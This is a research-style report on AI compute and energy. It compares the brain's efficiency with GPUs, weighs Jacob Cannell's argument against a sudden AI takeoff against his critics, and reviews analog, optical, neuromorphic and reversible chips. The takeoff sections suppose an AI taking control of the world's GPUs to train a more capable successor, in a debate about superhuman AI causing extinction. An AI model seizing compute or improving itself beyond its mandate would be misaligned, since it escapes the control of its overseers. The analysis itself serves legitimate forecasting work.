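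The range also has to cover learning, which Carlsmith calls a significant source of uncertainty. He adds nothing for chemical signals outside synapses or for brain cells other than neurons. These may affect how people think, but he expects them to need comparatively little computation because they are mostly slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

A second method estimates the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations per second could do the job of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. But the retina does more than the edge and motion detection he assumed. Scaling up from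 neural networks that predict its output more fully gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second for the whole brain, though these networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

Comparing the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, with image classifiers gives a lower estimate. An efficient image classifier needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people recognize about ten pictures a second. If the visual cortex did nothing else, scaling up from its 1–10% of the brain's neurons would give 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per second for the whole brain. But the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, so the true figure is probably much higher.

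At body temperature, the Landauer limit allows 20 watts to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each of the brain's operations erases at least one bit, the brain can do no more operations per second than that. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10^21.

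An amount of computation can be enough to match the brain's abilities without being equivalent to what the brain does. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an existing steel one. Studying the steel bridge can establish that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. Similarly, a computer might do everything a brain does with much less computation than it would take to imitate the brain's signals.

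### The brain against the chip

Dividing each estimate by 20 watts gives the brain's operations per joule. The table compares these figures with the peak efficiency of the H100 at 16 bits and of Rubin, on its efficient setting, at 4 bits.

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | FLOP per joule | Against H100, 16-bit | Against Rubin, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | Chip 3 times better | Chip 39 times better |
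| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | Brain 36 times better | Brain 2.6 times better |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | Brain 3,600 times better | Brain 260 times better |

The 4-bit column may be the fairer one, because measurements cited in Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) suggest that synapses in one brain region store about 5 bits each. But the comparison still overstates the chips' efficiency, because it uses their peak speed and leaves out the rest of the data center. Patel and Nishball's figure for a working H100 system is 0.29 trillion FLOP per joule, which makes the brain about 170 times as efficient at the central estimate. Cannell also thinks the brain uses 10 watts, not 20, which would double its efficiency in every row.

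A computer would have to match the brain's memory as well as its arithmetic. One H100 performs almost 10^15 FLOP per second, but it has too little memory to run a network the size of a brain. By Cannell's count, the brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, which at 5 bits each store about 125 terabytes. A leading GPU in 2023 held about a tenth of a terabyte. Around a thousand GPUs would be needed to hold one such network, but together they could run about a thousand copies of it, so Cannell estimates that each copy would need about a kilowatt.

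The brain avoids most memory traffic because each synapse both stores a connection's strength and does the calculation that uses it. A GPU has to fetch the strengths from memory centimetres away. Cannell calculates that reading a brain-sized network from memory 100 times a second to run a single copy would take 300 kilowatts. Running a thousand copies together, known as batching, uses much less energy per copy because the copies share each read from memory.

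### The energy of learning

A brain that runs at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh). The frontier training run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier would use 96 GWh on H100s, about 27,000 times as much.

This gap comes almost equally from the amount of arithmetic and the energy used per operation. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain does about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 20 years, so the training run does 160 times as much arithmetic. It also uses about 170 times as much energy per operation. If the brain's true rate were 10^17, the two would do similar amounts of arithmetic, and nearly the whole gap would come from the hardware's higher energy use per operation.

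Models also learn from far more text than people do. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell estimates that GPT-3 trained on about 50 human lifetimes of experience and GPT-4 on perhaps 1,000. GPT-4 had more factual knowledge than any one person but still seemed to lack much of an expert's ability to reason about new problems. The factor of 27,000 therefore compares learners that had different amounts of experience and acquired different abilities.

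It makes sense to leave evolution out of the brain's training energy. Evolution looks more like the research that finds a good training method, and the 96 GWh leaves out the experiments and failed runs from that research. Some people would include evolution, since babies are born with a brain structure and learning rules that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. One commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) thinks evolution is a better analogy than childhood for training a network. But the genome's 3 billion base pairs can hold only about 0.75 gigabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of what the synapses store, so genes can't set most connections individually.

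Counting the whole body instead of the brain alone makes less difference. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts, or 17 MWh over 20 years, which reduces the gap to about 5,600-fold. The whole body is the right measure of the energy needed to keep a person working, but the brain alone is more relevant to how efficient a computing device can be.

Copying changes the comparison most, because each person has to learn separately, while a developer can train a model once and run many copies. The training run used as much energy as the brains of about 27,000 people use while growing up, so if the model did the work of more people than that, it would have used less energy on learning than they did. Divided among 100 million users, the training energy is about 1 kilowatt-hour each, which a brain uses in two days.

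### Cannell's argument about takeoff

Cannell describes two possible worlds. In one, the brain is a million times less efficient than hardware could be, so chips can still become a million times more efficient after AI reaches human level. He equates this with perhaps two decades of normal progress, which AI researchers working at machine speed might achieve much sooner. (At the 40% a year that AI chips have averaged, it would take 41 years.) In the other, the brain is already near the limit, so AI uses up most of the possible improvement in matching it.

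He thinks we live in the second world, for these reasons:

1. A conventional computer must use far more energy per bit than the Landauer limit, because its signals have to be reliable and travel along wires.
2. Given those costs, the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency possible for a computer of its size.
3. Chips are approaching similar limits, so they will match the brain only when most of their possible improvement is over.
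4. The brain's learning methods are also good, so better software is unlikely to bring a sudden gain of many orders of magnitude.
5. AI is therefore unlikely to go from human level to far beyond it within days or hours.

Cannell was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction by default. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, because neurons must pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again. He gave this as one reason to think engineers could build a general intelligence much more efficient than the brain. Cannell rounds the figure to six orders of magnitude.

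### How close the brain is to a limit

Cannell says a reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt (eV), or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, which is roughly 55 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. He treats a wire as a row of devices, each about a nanometre long, that must each use that much energy to pass the bit on. This comes to about 1 watt for the brain's wiring, at an average of 10 bits per second.

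He then models a synapse as an analog multiplier, which represents a number by how many charged particles cross it. That count varies randomly, which limits precision, and each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many particles. A multiplication at 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 particles. For the whole brain this adds between 0.1 and 1 watt, so the total minimum is a watt or two of the 10 watts he thinks the brain uses.

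Cannell and Yudkowsky differ mostly because they include different things in the minimum energy. If the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, each operation uses about 620,000 eV. The table compares this with three possible minimums.

| What the minimum covers | Minimum per operation | Brain uses |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing two 8-bit numbers at the Landauer limit | 0.3 eV | 2 million times as much |
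| One 8-bit analog multiplication | 6,000 eV | 100 times as much |
| Sending the signals along ordinary wires | 60,000 eV | 10 times as much |

The smallest figure comes from *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil. DaemonicSigil argues that a reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a computer erasing the bit could in principle recover all of that energy except the Landauer minimum. They also argue that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

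Cannell answered that he means only irreversible computers, which lose the energy of each signal as heat. Brains and present chips both work this way. Reversible computers could do better, but he doubts they will be practical at room temperature, and he thinks light is too bulky to carry signals over the short connections inside a chip. He conceded that he should write "limits for conventional computation" when that is what he means. Most of his claim survives, but as a forecast about what engineers can build, which is less certain than a law of thermodynamics.

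Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, disputes even the forecast's physical basis. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), he points out that an ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch, but about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a bit reliably down a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and because losses rise with the square of the voltage, their wires lose about half a million times more energy than they need to. Tiny voltage converters or new kinds of switch could avoid this, and researchers have built some of these in the lab, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

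His explanation also accounts for Cannell's best evidence. Cannell's formula predicts roughly 100 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per bit per millimetre of wire, close to what real chips use. But the standard formula, capacitance times voltage squared, gives the same answer for today's wires at 0.7 volts, so the match reflects the voltage that engineers chose and doesn't show that they have reached a limit.

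A commenter called spxtr pointed out that a 100-metre coaxial cable can carry information using about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than the lowest value Cannell's model allows. This rules out the model as a general law of wires, though it doesn't show that chips could be as efficient, because the cable is much thicker than the wires on a chip. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had organized a prize for checking Cannell's claims, was sympathetic to them at first, but after the contest he was "much more skeptical" and thought the wire model was probably invalid.

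A weakness of Cannell's account of synapses is that it depends on 8-bit precision. A participant in the prize discussion asked why sending one spike requires some 10,000 signalling molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cell must pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse has to store a connection's strength, update it and multiply by it, and that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors to do the same. By his own rule, multiplying at the 5 bits he cites from measurements, rather than 8, would need about 1/64 as many particles. He expects a minority of precise synapses to account for most of the total, which is plausible but uncertain.

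Estimates of the CMOS ceiling provide a check that doesn't rely on Cannell's model of wires. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling is about 6 times that at 16 bits and 94 times that at 4 bits. At 16 bits, Frank and Edwards's tenfold improvement on the H100 would still leave chips less than a third as efficient as the brain. Conventional hardware could become thousands of times more efficient than the brain only if the brain's computation were near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

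The brain's energy efficiency is probably within about a factor of 100 of what conventional chips could achieve. Yudkowsky's larger gap may well exist between the brain and the thermodynamic limit, but no one knows how to build a computer that would exploit it.

### How much room is left at human level

Even if the brain is near the limit, AI doesn't have to be as efficient to match its abilities. Cannell himself wrote in 2022 that if developers fully understood how the brain learns, they could already train a brain-sized model and run a thousand copies on about a thousand GPUs, each using up to a kilowatt. Each copy would have human-level ability but use up to 100 times the brain's 10 watts, so hardware could still become up to 100 times more efficient before it matched the brain.

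A hundredfold gain in energy efficiency, from a kilowatt per copy to 10 watts, would let the 30 GW of AI data center capacity that existed at the end of 2025 run 3 billion such copies instead of 30 million. The gain would probably not be sudden. It would take nearly 14 years if efficiency improved by 40% a year, and Cannell notes that new chips take months or years to bring into production.

AI has also surpassed people at some tasks by using more hardware, even though that hardware is less efficient than the brain. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed the best human players at Go after training on 5,000 of Google's chips. Cannell objects that Go is so simple that a large brain is mostly wasted on it. That is a good reason not to generalize from Go to all of human thought, but it doesn't show that harder tasks require chips as efficient as the brain.

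His claim that chips are running out of room to improve has held up better. Nvidia's recent gains have come mostly from using numbers with fewer bits, as he expected. But slow progress in chips would prevent a sudden takeoff only if takeoff depended on better chips.

### Algorithms instead of hardware

Several of Cannell's critics replied that Yudkowsky's scenario depends mainly on software. An AI that found a much better algorithm could become more capable on the same chips with the same power, however close those chips were to their physical limits.

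Cannell also argues that there is probably no software method radically better than neural networks, because evolution arrived at similar brain designs in several separate lineages and human researchers then found that neural networks work best for AI. He adds that people recognize objects in a fraction of a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps between groups of slow neurons, so the brain's visual circuits can't contain many unnecessary steps.

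This argument is much weaker than the one about hardware, and Cannell himself calls it "softer and less quantitative". The brain's use of few steps in vision doesn't show that it reasons or learns with as little computation as possible. Evolution was also limited to designs that work with slow neurons, so it may have missed methods that need many fast steps in a row. The same two lines of evidence might equally mean that both brains and current AI are far from optimal.

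The learning comparison suggests there is room for improvement. At the central estimate, a young adult has used 160 times less computation than a frontier training run. Some of the extra computation goes toward the model's broader knowledge, but the brain still shows that a system can learn to reason with far less computation and data than present methods use. Cannell agrees that AI researchers have more to learn from the brain, but he doesn't expect the gains to be sudden or to reach many orders of magnitude.

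### When energy is too cheap to matter

Others accept that the brain is efficient but deny that this limits AI. A system with human ability that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $4 an hour, well below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The chips would cost more than the electricity, but the owner could still afford to waste energy on a scale that no animal could survive.

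In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, critics compare brains and AI to birds and planes. A bird may fly further than a jet per calorie, but a jet carries hundreds of people and flies much faster. Planes became useful without matching birds' energy efficiency, and an AI the size of a factory could likewise outperform people without matching the brain's.

A brain-like computer could also use more energy to run faster. Cannell calculates that one using 10 watts at the speed of neurons would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster. A company could easily afford that much power, but an animal's body could not supply it, which he thinks is why brains are slow.

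Cannell largely accepts these points. He expects AI to surpass people through scale, speed and power, and he agrees that chip production is a tighter constraint than electricity. He replies that energy would matter at the scale of a whole population of AI systems. By his estimate, the world produces less than 5 terawatts, which would support at most 250 million AI systems at 20 kilowatts each. He also expects electricity to become a larger share of the cost as chips get cheaper. Both points could limit a very large AI economy, but 250 million tireless workers would be more than enough to transform the world before it reached those limits.

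### What the argument rules out

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell turns from energy to the supply of chips. He estimates that training a human-level system takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP and that each further level of ability takes ten times as much. The world then had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. At the upper estimate, even an AI that controlled all of them would need more than a week to train a system one level above human.

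This is a better argument against a takeoff within days than the brain-efficiency argument, but it weakens as companies build more data centers. If the 30 GW of capacity in place at the end of 2025 had all been H100s, they could have performed about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP a day at peak. The same step would take 16 hours with all of them, or about a week with the tenth that Cannell assumed an AI could rent. He would add that distributed training is slow and that the rest of the world also grows more capable each year. The bound holds only if the AI finds no better training method, so it also depends on his claim about software.

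Cannell's best-supported premise is that the brain is energy-efficient, though it holds only for conventional hardware and only to within about a factor of 100. Even so, it makes a sudden millionfold gain from better chips very unlikely. His claim that reaching human ability uses up the available room for improvement is inconsistent with his own numbers, and his claim about software remains unproven. The brain's 20-watt power use is therefore evidence against a hard takeoff driven by better chips, but it is little guide to what an AI could achieve by improving its algorithms or using more chips.

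## Neuromorphic, analog and other unconventional hardware

Engineers have proposed several kinds of chip that might use a hundredth of the energy of today's GPUs, or less. The largest reported savings come from simulations, projections and measurements of single components. Measured gains in complete systems are much smaller, and some of these systems are less efficient than a GPU. This is partly because the technology is immature and partly because AI systems spend much of their energy on things other than multiplication.

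Each design targets a different source of energy use. Neuromorphic chips are inspired by the brain and compute only when a signal arrives. In-memory chips do arithmetic where they store a model's weights, so they don't have to fetch them. Optical processors multiply with light, which avoids charging wires during the multiplication. Probabilistic chips get random numbers from electrical noise instead of calculating them. Reversible chips recover most of the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat when they switch.

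### Multiplying inside a memory array

The main operation in a neural network is multiplying a grid of weights by a list of inputs. An analog in-memory chip does this with electric currents. Its wires form a grid of rows and columns, with a memory cell at each crossing. *ROMER* (2026), a paper on running language models on such chips, describes how the cells store weights as conductances. A cell's conductance is how easily current flows through it. The multiplication has five steps:

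1. The chip sets the conductance of each cell to represent one weight.
2. It applies each input to a row as a voltage.
3. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its voltage times its conductance, so each cell multiplies one input by one weight.
4. All the currents in a column flow into the same wire. By Kirchhoff's current law, they add up.
5. A converter at the end of the column measures the total and turns it into a digital number.

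Suppose a column has two cells with conductances of 20 and 50 microsiemens, and their inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts. The cells pass 2 and 10 microamperes, so the column carries 12 microamperes. The chip has done two multiplications and an addition without moving either weight.

*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) describes a chip by IBM and the memory maker Micron that does this in arrays with 512 inputs and 256 outputs. Each array performs 131,072 multiplications in 360 nanoseconds. A conductance can't be negative, so the chip uses up to four cells for each weight and subtracts one column's current from another's. It feeds in each 8-bit input as a series of pulses, for example with longer pulses for the more significant bits, and measures the total charge that flows.

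### Where the savings go

Converting the results back to digital form uses much of the energy that analog multiplication saves. A column of 256 cells needs only one conversion for 256 multiplications, so larger arrays use less conversion energy per multiplication. But larger arrays also need longer wires, which have more resistance. This lowers the voltage at distant cells and distorts the result. For this reason, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024) limited their arrays to 64 by 64 cells in *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*.

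Analog-to-digital conversion takes more energy at higher precision. Recording the exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit and 4-bit numbers could take 20 bits. Analog chips use much coarser converters, which miss small differences. *A New Kind of Computer*, an article by the optical hardware company Lightmatter, says that the energy used in optical computing rises exponentially with precision. Lightmatter amplifies the signal before converting it so that the converter can detect smaller differences, but the largest values may exceed the converter's range.

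Analog results also contain errors that digital ones don't. Narayanan and colleagues set each cell to one of 16 levels, which should give 4 bits of precision. Imperfect programming, wire resistance and rounding reduced the accuracy to that of a digital chip with 3- to 4-bit weights.

Stored values also change over time. Phase-change memory stores values in a material that switches between a crystalline and a glassy state, and the material's conductance drifts after programming. In cells that store a value as electric charge, the charge leaks away. In the silicon cells that Leroux and colleagues simulated, the stored voltage fell by about two thirds in 5 milliseconds.

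In-memory computing saves the most energy when the weights never change. But a language model's attention mechanism relates each token to earlier ones using stored results called keys and values, and the model has to write new ones for every token. Leroux and colleagues argue that non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, is too slow for this, takes too much energy to write and wears out too soon. *ROMER* nevertheless considers chips that store keys and values in non-volatile memory, so researchers don't agree on whether to use it for attention.

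### From a hundredfold gain to 2.5-fold

A rule named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl shows how much a better component can improve a whole system:

total improvement = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the system's energy that the component uses, and s is the factor by which its energy use falls. Suppose multiplication takes 60% of the energy and new hardware cuts that use by a factor of 100. The system's efficiency then improves by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.46. Cutting the energy used for multiplication to zero would raise that only to 2.5. To make the whole system ten times more efficient, new hardware would have to affect at least 90% of its energy use.

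Even 60% is an overestimate. In Google's measurements of its Gemini service, AI chips used 58% of the energy, and arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of what an H100 uses at its peak, so arithmetic probably takes about 12% of a service's energy. A device that made arithmetic free and changed nothing else would make the service only 1.14 times as efficient. In-memory computing can do better because it also avoids fetching weights.

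The gain from analog chips depends on whether the model is reading a prompt or generating text. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026), a paper on reducing errors in these chips, notes that arithmetic usually limits the speed of reading a prompt, so more efficient multiplication helps the whole system. When the model generates text, memory traffic reduces the gain. The paper argues that AI workloads are becoming better suited to analog chips, because agents read long inputs and servers batch more requests.

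Batching reduces the energy GPUs use per request to fetch weights, so a chip that never fetches them has less of an advantage. In large data centers, analog chips would have to save energy mainly on arithmetic to compete. They have a better chance in phones, cameras and robots, which usually handle one request at a time.

### Analog chips

IBM's phase-change chips of 2023 are among the most complete analog demonstrations. Narayanan and colleagues include two of them in a comparison of recent designs. One stored 8.5 million weights and ran a speech recognition network with an accuracy loss of 0.9 percentage points. The other stored 4 million weights and classified small images with a loss of 0.86 percentage points. Individual arrays on the first chip performed 20 trillion operations per joule, and those on the second performed 9.8 trillion.

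The IBM–Micron chip is less efficient, at 4.2 trillion operations per joule, but it stores far more weights in the same area. It consists of a logic chip bonded to a wafer of flash memory, which stacks cells in many layers. It holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, about 70 times the density of the better phase-change chip. At that density, the arrays and converters for a model with 100 billion weights would cover about 20,000 square millimetres, or roughly 25 large chips. The phase-change design would need about 1,900 large chips.

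So far, Narayanan and colleagues have run an image network with 11 million weights. It scored 95.96% on a test with ten categories, compared with 96.39% in software. On a test with 100 categories, the score fell further, from 79.8% in software to 76.57% on the chip. The chip did only the multiplications by stored weights, and ordinary software did everything else. The figure of 4.2 trillion operations per joule therefore covers only the arrays and their supporting circuits.

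Leroux and colleagues report a far larger energy saving for attention. They designed memory cells that store keys and values as electric charge, which can be written quickly and with little wear. In circuit simulations based on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, attention used 40,000 times less energy than on a small Nvidia Jetson computer and 90,000 times less than on an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU. Retraining brought the model's performance close to the original's on most tests, but its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 27.9%, compared with 32.6% for the original.

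Those factors cover neither the layers with fixed weights, which make up most of the model, nor the power that the GPUs draw when idle. In the simulation, one of the model's 144 attention units uses 6.1 billionths of a joule per token, so all of them together use slightly less than a millionth of a joule. Even at an H100's peak efficiency, the arithmetic for GPT-2's 124 million weights would take about 200 times as much energy. Digital control circuits account for about two thirds of the attention units' remaining energy use, so more efficient analog parts would save little more.

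### Digital chips that hold the whole model

NorthPole, an IBM research chip, avoids fetching weights from separate memory chips but does its arithmetic digitally, so it doesn't need converters between analog and digital signals. It has 256 cores, each with its own memory. The chip holds only 224 megabytes in total, so a language model has to run across many chips.

*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model running on 84 NorthPole cards in six servers. The model used 4-bit weights and matched the original's average score on 19 benchmarks. The servers drew 10.0 kilowatts and generated about 10,300 tokens a second for 28 users, or roughly 1 joule per token. Few other results for unconventional hardware cover whole servers running a useful language model.

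DeBole and colleagues did not run the same test on a GPU. A rough estimate using Epoch AI's assumptions for GPT-4o, including 10% utilization, is that an H100 would need about 0.2 joules per token for a model of this size. NorthPole's figure is about five times higher. However, each NorthPole user gets a token every 2.8 milliseconds, much faster than GPUs usually deliver with large batches. IBM also built the chip with an older manufacturing process than Nvidia used for the H100.

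The small memory probably explains much of the energy use. Requests pass from card to card through about 80 stages, but the chips can hold the keys and values of only 28 users, so at most about a third of the stages can be busy at once while the model generates text. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the maximum text length, the system could serve only 14 users, and its output halved.

A smaller model suits the system better. In an earlier NorthPole test, a model with 3 billion parameters ran on only 16 cards and generated 28,356 tokens a second. The cards drew 672 watts, which works out to 0.024 joules per token. But the server that holds the cards draws 615 watts when idle, and including that power nearly doubles the energy per token.

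Estimates for unbuilt hardware can be even more misleading. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) calculates that an analog design could run a 7-billion-parameter model on 0.3 millijoules per token, excluding signal conversion. This is over 3,000 times less than the larger NorthPole system used for a model of similar size, but the analog figure covers only the energy to read the memory cells, while the NorthPole figure covers everything in six working servers.

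### Neuromorphic chips

Intel's Loihi 2 is a neuromorphic chip with 120 cores that simulate neurons. Each neuron keeps its state in nearby memory and sends a message to others only when its output is non-zero. The chip saves energy when most neurons are inactive, but in ordinary language models nearly every neuron is active for every token.

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with 370 million parameters. Its main weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1, up to a shared scale factor, so addition and subtraction can replace most multiplication. About 35% of these weights are zero, and Loihi 2 can skip them. The model also summarizes earlier text in a state of fixed size, so its energy per token doesn't rise as the text gets longer.

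Abreu and colleagues ran one of the model's repeated blocks on a Loihi 2 chip and estimated the performance of the whole model from preliminary tests. They estimated that generating text would take 0.405 joules per token. Two conventional models of similar size took 0.72 to 1.2 joules on a Jetson, so Loihi 2 would use between a third and just over half as much energy. The Jetson models ran at 16 bits, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights. One of the Jetson models, a Qwen model, also averaged 51.1 on six language tests, compared with 39.6 for the model on Loihi 2.

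Loihi 2's energy advantage over a large GPU depends on how many users the GPU serves at once. An H100 running the same model for one user took about 10 joules per token, 25 times as much as Loihi 2, but it was almost idle, generating only 13 tokens a second. If it served 64 users at once and drew twice the power, each token would take about 0.3 joules, less than on Loihi 2. When reading a 16,000-token prompt, which keeps a GPU busy even with one user, the H100 used a quarter as much energy per token as Loihi 2. Neuromorphic chips therefore look most promising for small devices that react to occasional signals.

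### Optical processors

Passing light through a material that dims it by a chosen amount multiplies its brightness by a weight. A detector that collects several beams adds the results. The multiplication takes very little energy, but the system still needs light sources, detectors, memory and usually converters.

Lightmatter has built a processor that runs ordinary neural networks, including the image model ResNet and the language model BERT, with accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital hardware. It performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100 at its peak. Control circuits have to stabilize each of the processor's million temperature-sensitive optical components.

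Speed may be a better reason to compute with light. Lightelligence's chip, which has a 64-by-64 optical array, can solve one type of optimization problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). This speed does not make the chip more efficient for language models, which do different work and need far more memory.

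Microsoft has tried to avoid most conversions between analog and digital. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that sends a signal around a loop of optical and electronic parts. In each 20-nanosecond pass, light does the multiplication and analog electronics do the other operations. Once the signal settles into a stable state, the machine converts it to digital form. Noise matters less because each pass pulls the signal back towards that state.

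The machine has 16 light sources and holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks in turn. It has classified simple images of handwritten digits and clothing. A digital computer first reduces each image from 784 numbers to 16, and this takes 12,544 weights, far more than the 256 in the optical part.

Kalinin and colleagues project that a version with 100 million weights would perform 500 trillion operations per joule, more than 100 times as many as the GPUs they chose for comparison. The table compares this projection with measured devices and Nvidia's recent chips.

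| Hardware | Number format | Trillions of operations per joule | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | 16-bit | 0.8 | Complete processor package |
| IBM–Micron flash chip | 8-bit inputs, about 3-bit weights | 4.2 | Arrays and supporting circuits |
| IBM phase-change chips | 8-bit inputs, analog weights | 9.8 and 20 | Single arrays |
| Microsoft's optical computer | 8-bit | 500 | Projection for a larger machine |
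| Nvidia GB200 | 8-bit | 4.2 | Peak speed at rated power |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8-bit | 7.6–9.7 | Peak speed at rated power |

Most existing devices are in the same efficiency range as Nvidia's chips. GPUs fall far below their peak efficiency when they generate text, so an analog array that stayed busy could have a larger advantage than the table suggests. But a complete analog system would also lose energy to communication and digital processing, which the array figures leave out.

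### Probabilistic and reversible chips

Some AI methods depend on drawing many random samples. An ordinary chip calculates pseudo-random numbers through a series of exact steps. A probabilistic chip contains circuits that flip between 0 and 1 because of thermal noise, and voltages set how often each value appears. Linking the circuits makes some combinations of values more likely than others, so the chip can sample directly from a complicated distribution. Extropic, an American startup, is developing such chips.

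Probabilistic chips do little for current language models, which use almost all their computation to calculate the probabilities for the next token and then make one random choice. To benefit from these chips, developers would need models that do most of their computation by sampling and are as capable as current ones.

Reversible chips could in principle run any program. An ordinary circuit connects a wire to its power supply abruptly, which wastes CV²/2 as heat when it charges a wire of capacitance C to voltage V. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually over a time t, so it loses only about CV² × RC/t, where R is the wire's resistance. If t is 100 times RC, the chip wastes 50 times less energy than the ordinary circuit. It can also return the charge to the supply later for reuse.

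To recover the charge, the circuit must not erase information. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues explain in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* that the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for reversible operations, because they erase nothing. But programs built from reversible operations generally need extra memory to keep their intermediate results or extra steps to undo them.

Some ordinary operations also erase very little. DeBenedictis and colleagues analyzed an artificial synapse that rarely receives anything new to learn, and found that its minimum energy per operation was less than a thousandth of a typical logic gate's. Present chips use so much more energy than the Landauer limit that this makes no practical difference yet.

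Frank and Edwards calculate that reversible switching could make the basic circuits of a conventional chip up to about 400 times more efficient. Leakage prevents larger gains because transistors leak more energy the longer each operation takes. The chip also needs a power source that can take charge back. The Sandia researchers designed a resonant circuit for this, and in a simple simulation it lost only about 0.2% of its stored energy per cycle.

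Reversible chips gain the most when they run slowly and use very little power for their size. At standard voltages and with 2022 technology, Frank and Edwards find a 21-fold gain at 0.18 watts per square centimetre. The gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the power density, so it would disappear at around 80 watts per square centimetre, close to an H100's power density. To achieve large gains, reversible chips would therefore need far more silicon to do the same work in the same time. Vaire, another startup, is trying to make them commercially, but its success may depend as much on cheap silicon as on good circuits.

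### Training and running

Most of these devices can run a model but could not train a large one. Training changes nearly every weight at every step, often more than 100,000 times. Flash memory has to erase a whole block of cells before reprogramming them one by one. A cell with 16 levels also can't record the tiny changes training requires, so a digital computer would have to keep a more precise copy of the weights.

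Engineers therefore train the model digitally and then transfer it to the hardware. Kalinin and colleagues trained theirs using a simulation of their machine that includes its measured imperfections. They argue that training accounts for less than 10% of the energy in commercial deployments and is not worth targeting. That may be true of companies that use finished models, but frontier developers also need a lot of computing power for experiments and training.

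*Model-free optical processors using in situ reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization* points out that training in simulation is inherently limited because a simulation never captures a physical device perfectly, so it trains on the device itself. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* did the same with an optical chip that can update its weights 60 billion times a second. The chip learned to classify images of 112 by 112 pixels. It performs 120 billion operations a second, which is about 8,000 times slower than an H100.

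NorthPole also relies on GPUs for training. Its 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy when IBM converted it to 4-bit weights, and eight H100s spent up to two weeks restoring it. That would cost at most about $5,400 at $2 per chip-hour, so adapting small models is not a serious obstacle. Reversible chips are the main exception to this reliance on GPUs, since they are digital and could do training arithmetic as exactly as a GPU.

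### What adoption by 2030 would take

Unconventional chips have to compete with GPUs that keep improving. If the efficiency of conventional chips grows 40% a year, they will be almost four times as efficient in 2030 as in 2026, so a new design four times as efficient as today's GPUs would by then have almost no advantage. Kalinin and colleagues compared their projection with GPUs that perform 4.5 trillion operations per joule, and Rubin's peak is already about twice that.

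Analog and optical devices also need to hold far more weights. Microsoft's machine would need about 25,000 times its present 4,096 weights to reach the 100 million in the projection, and frontier models are much larger still. The flash design is closer because its memory is already dense, but its makers have not yet shown that it can run a language model.

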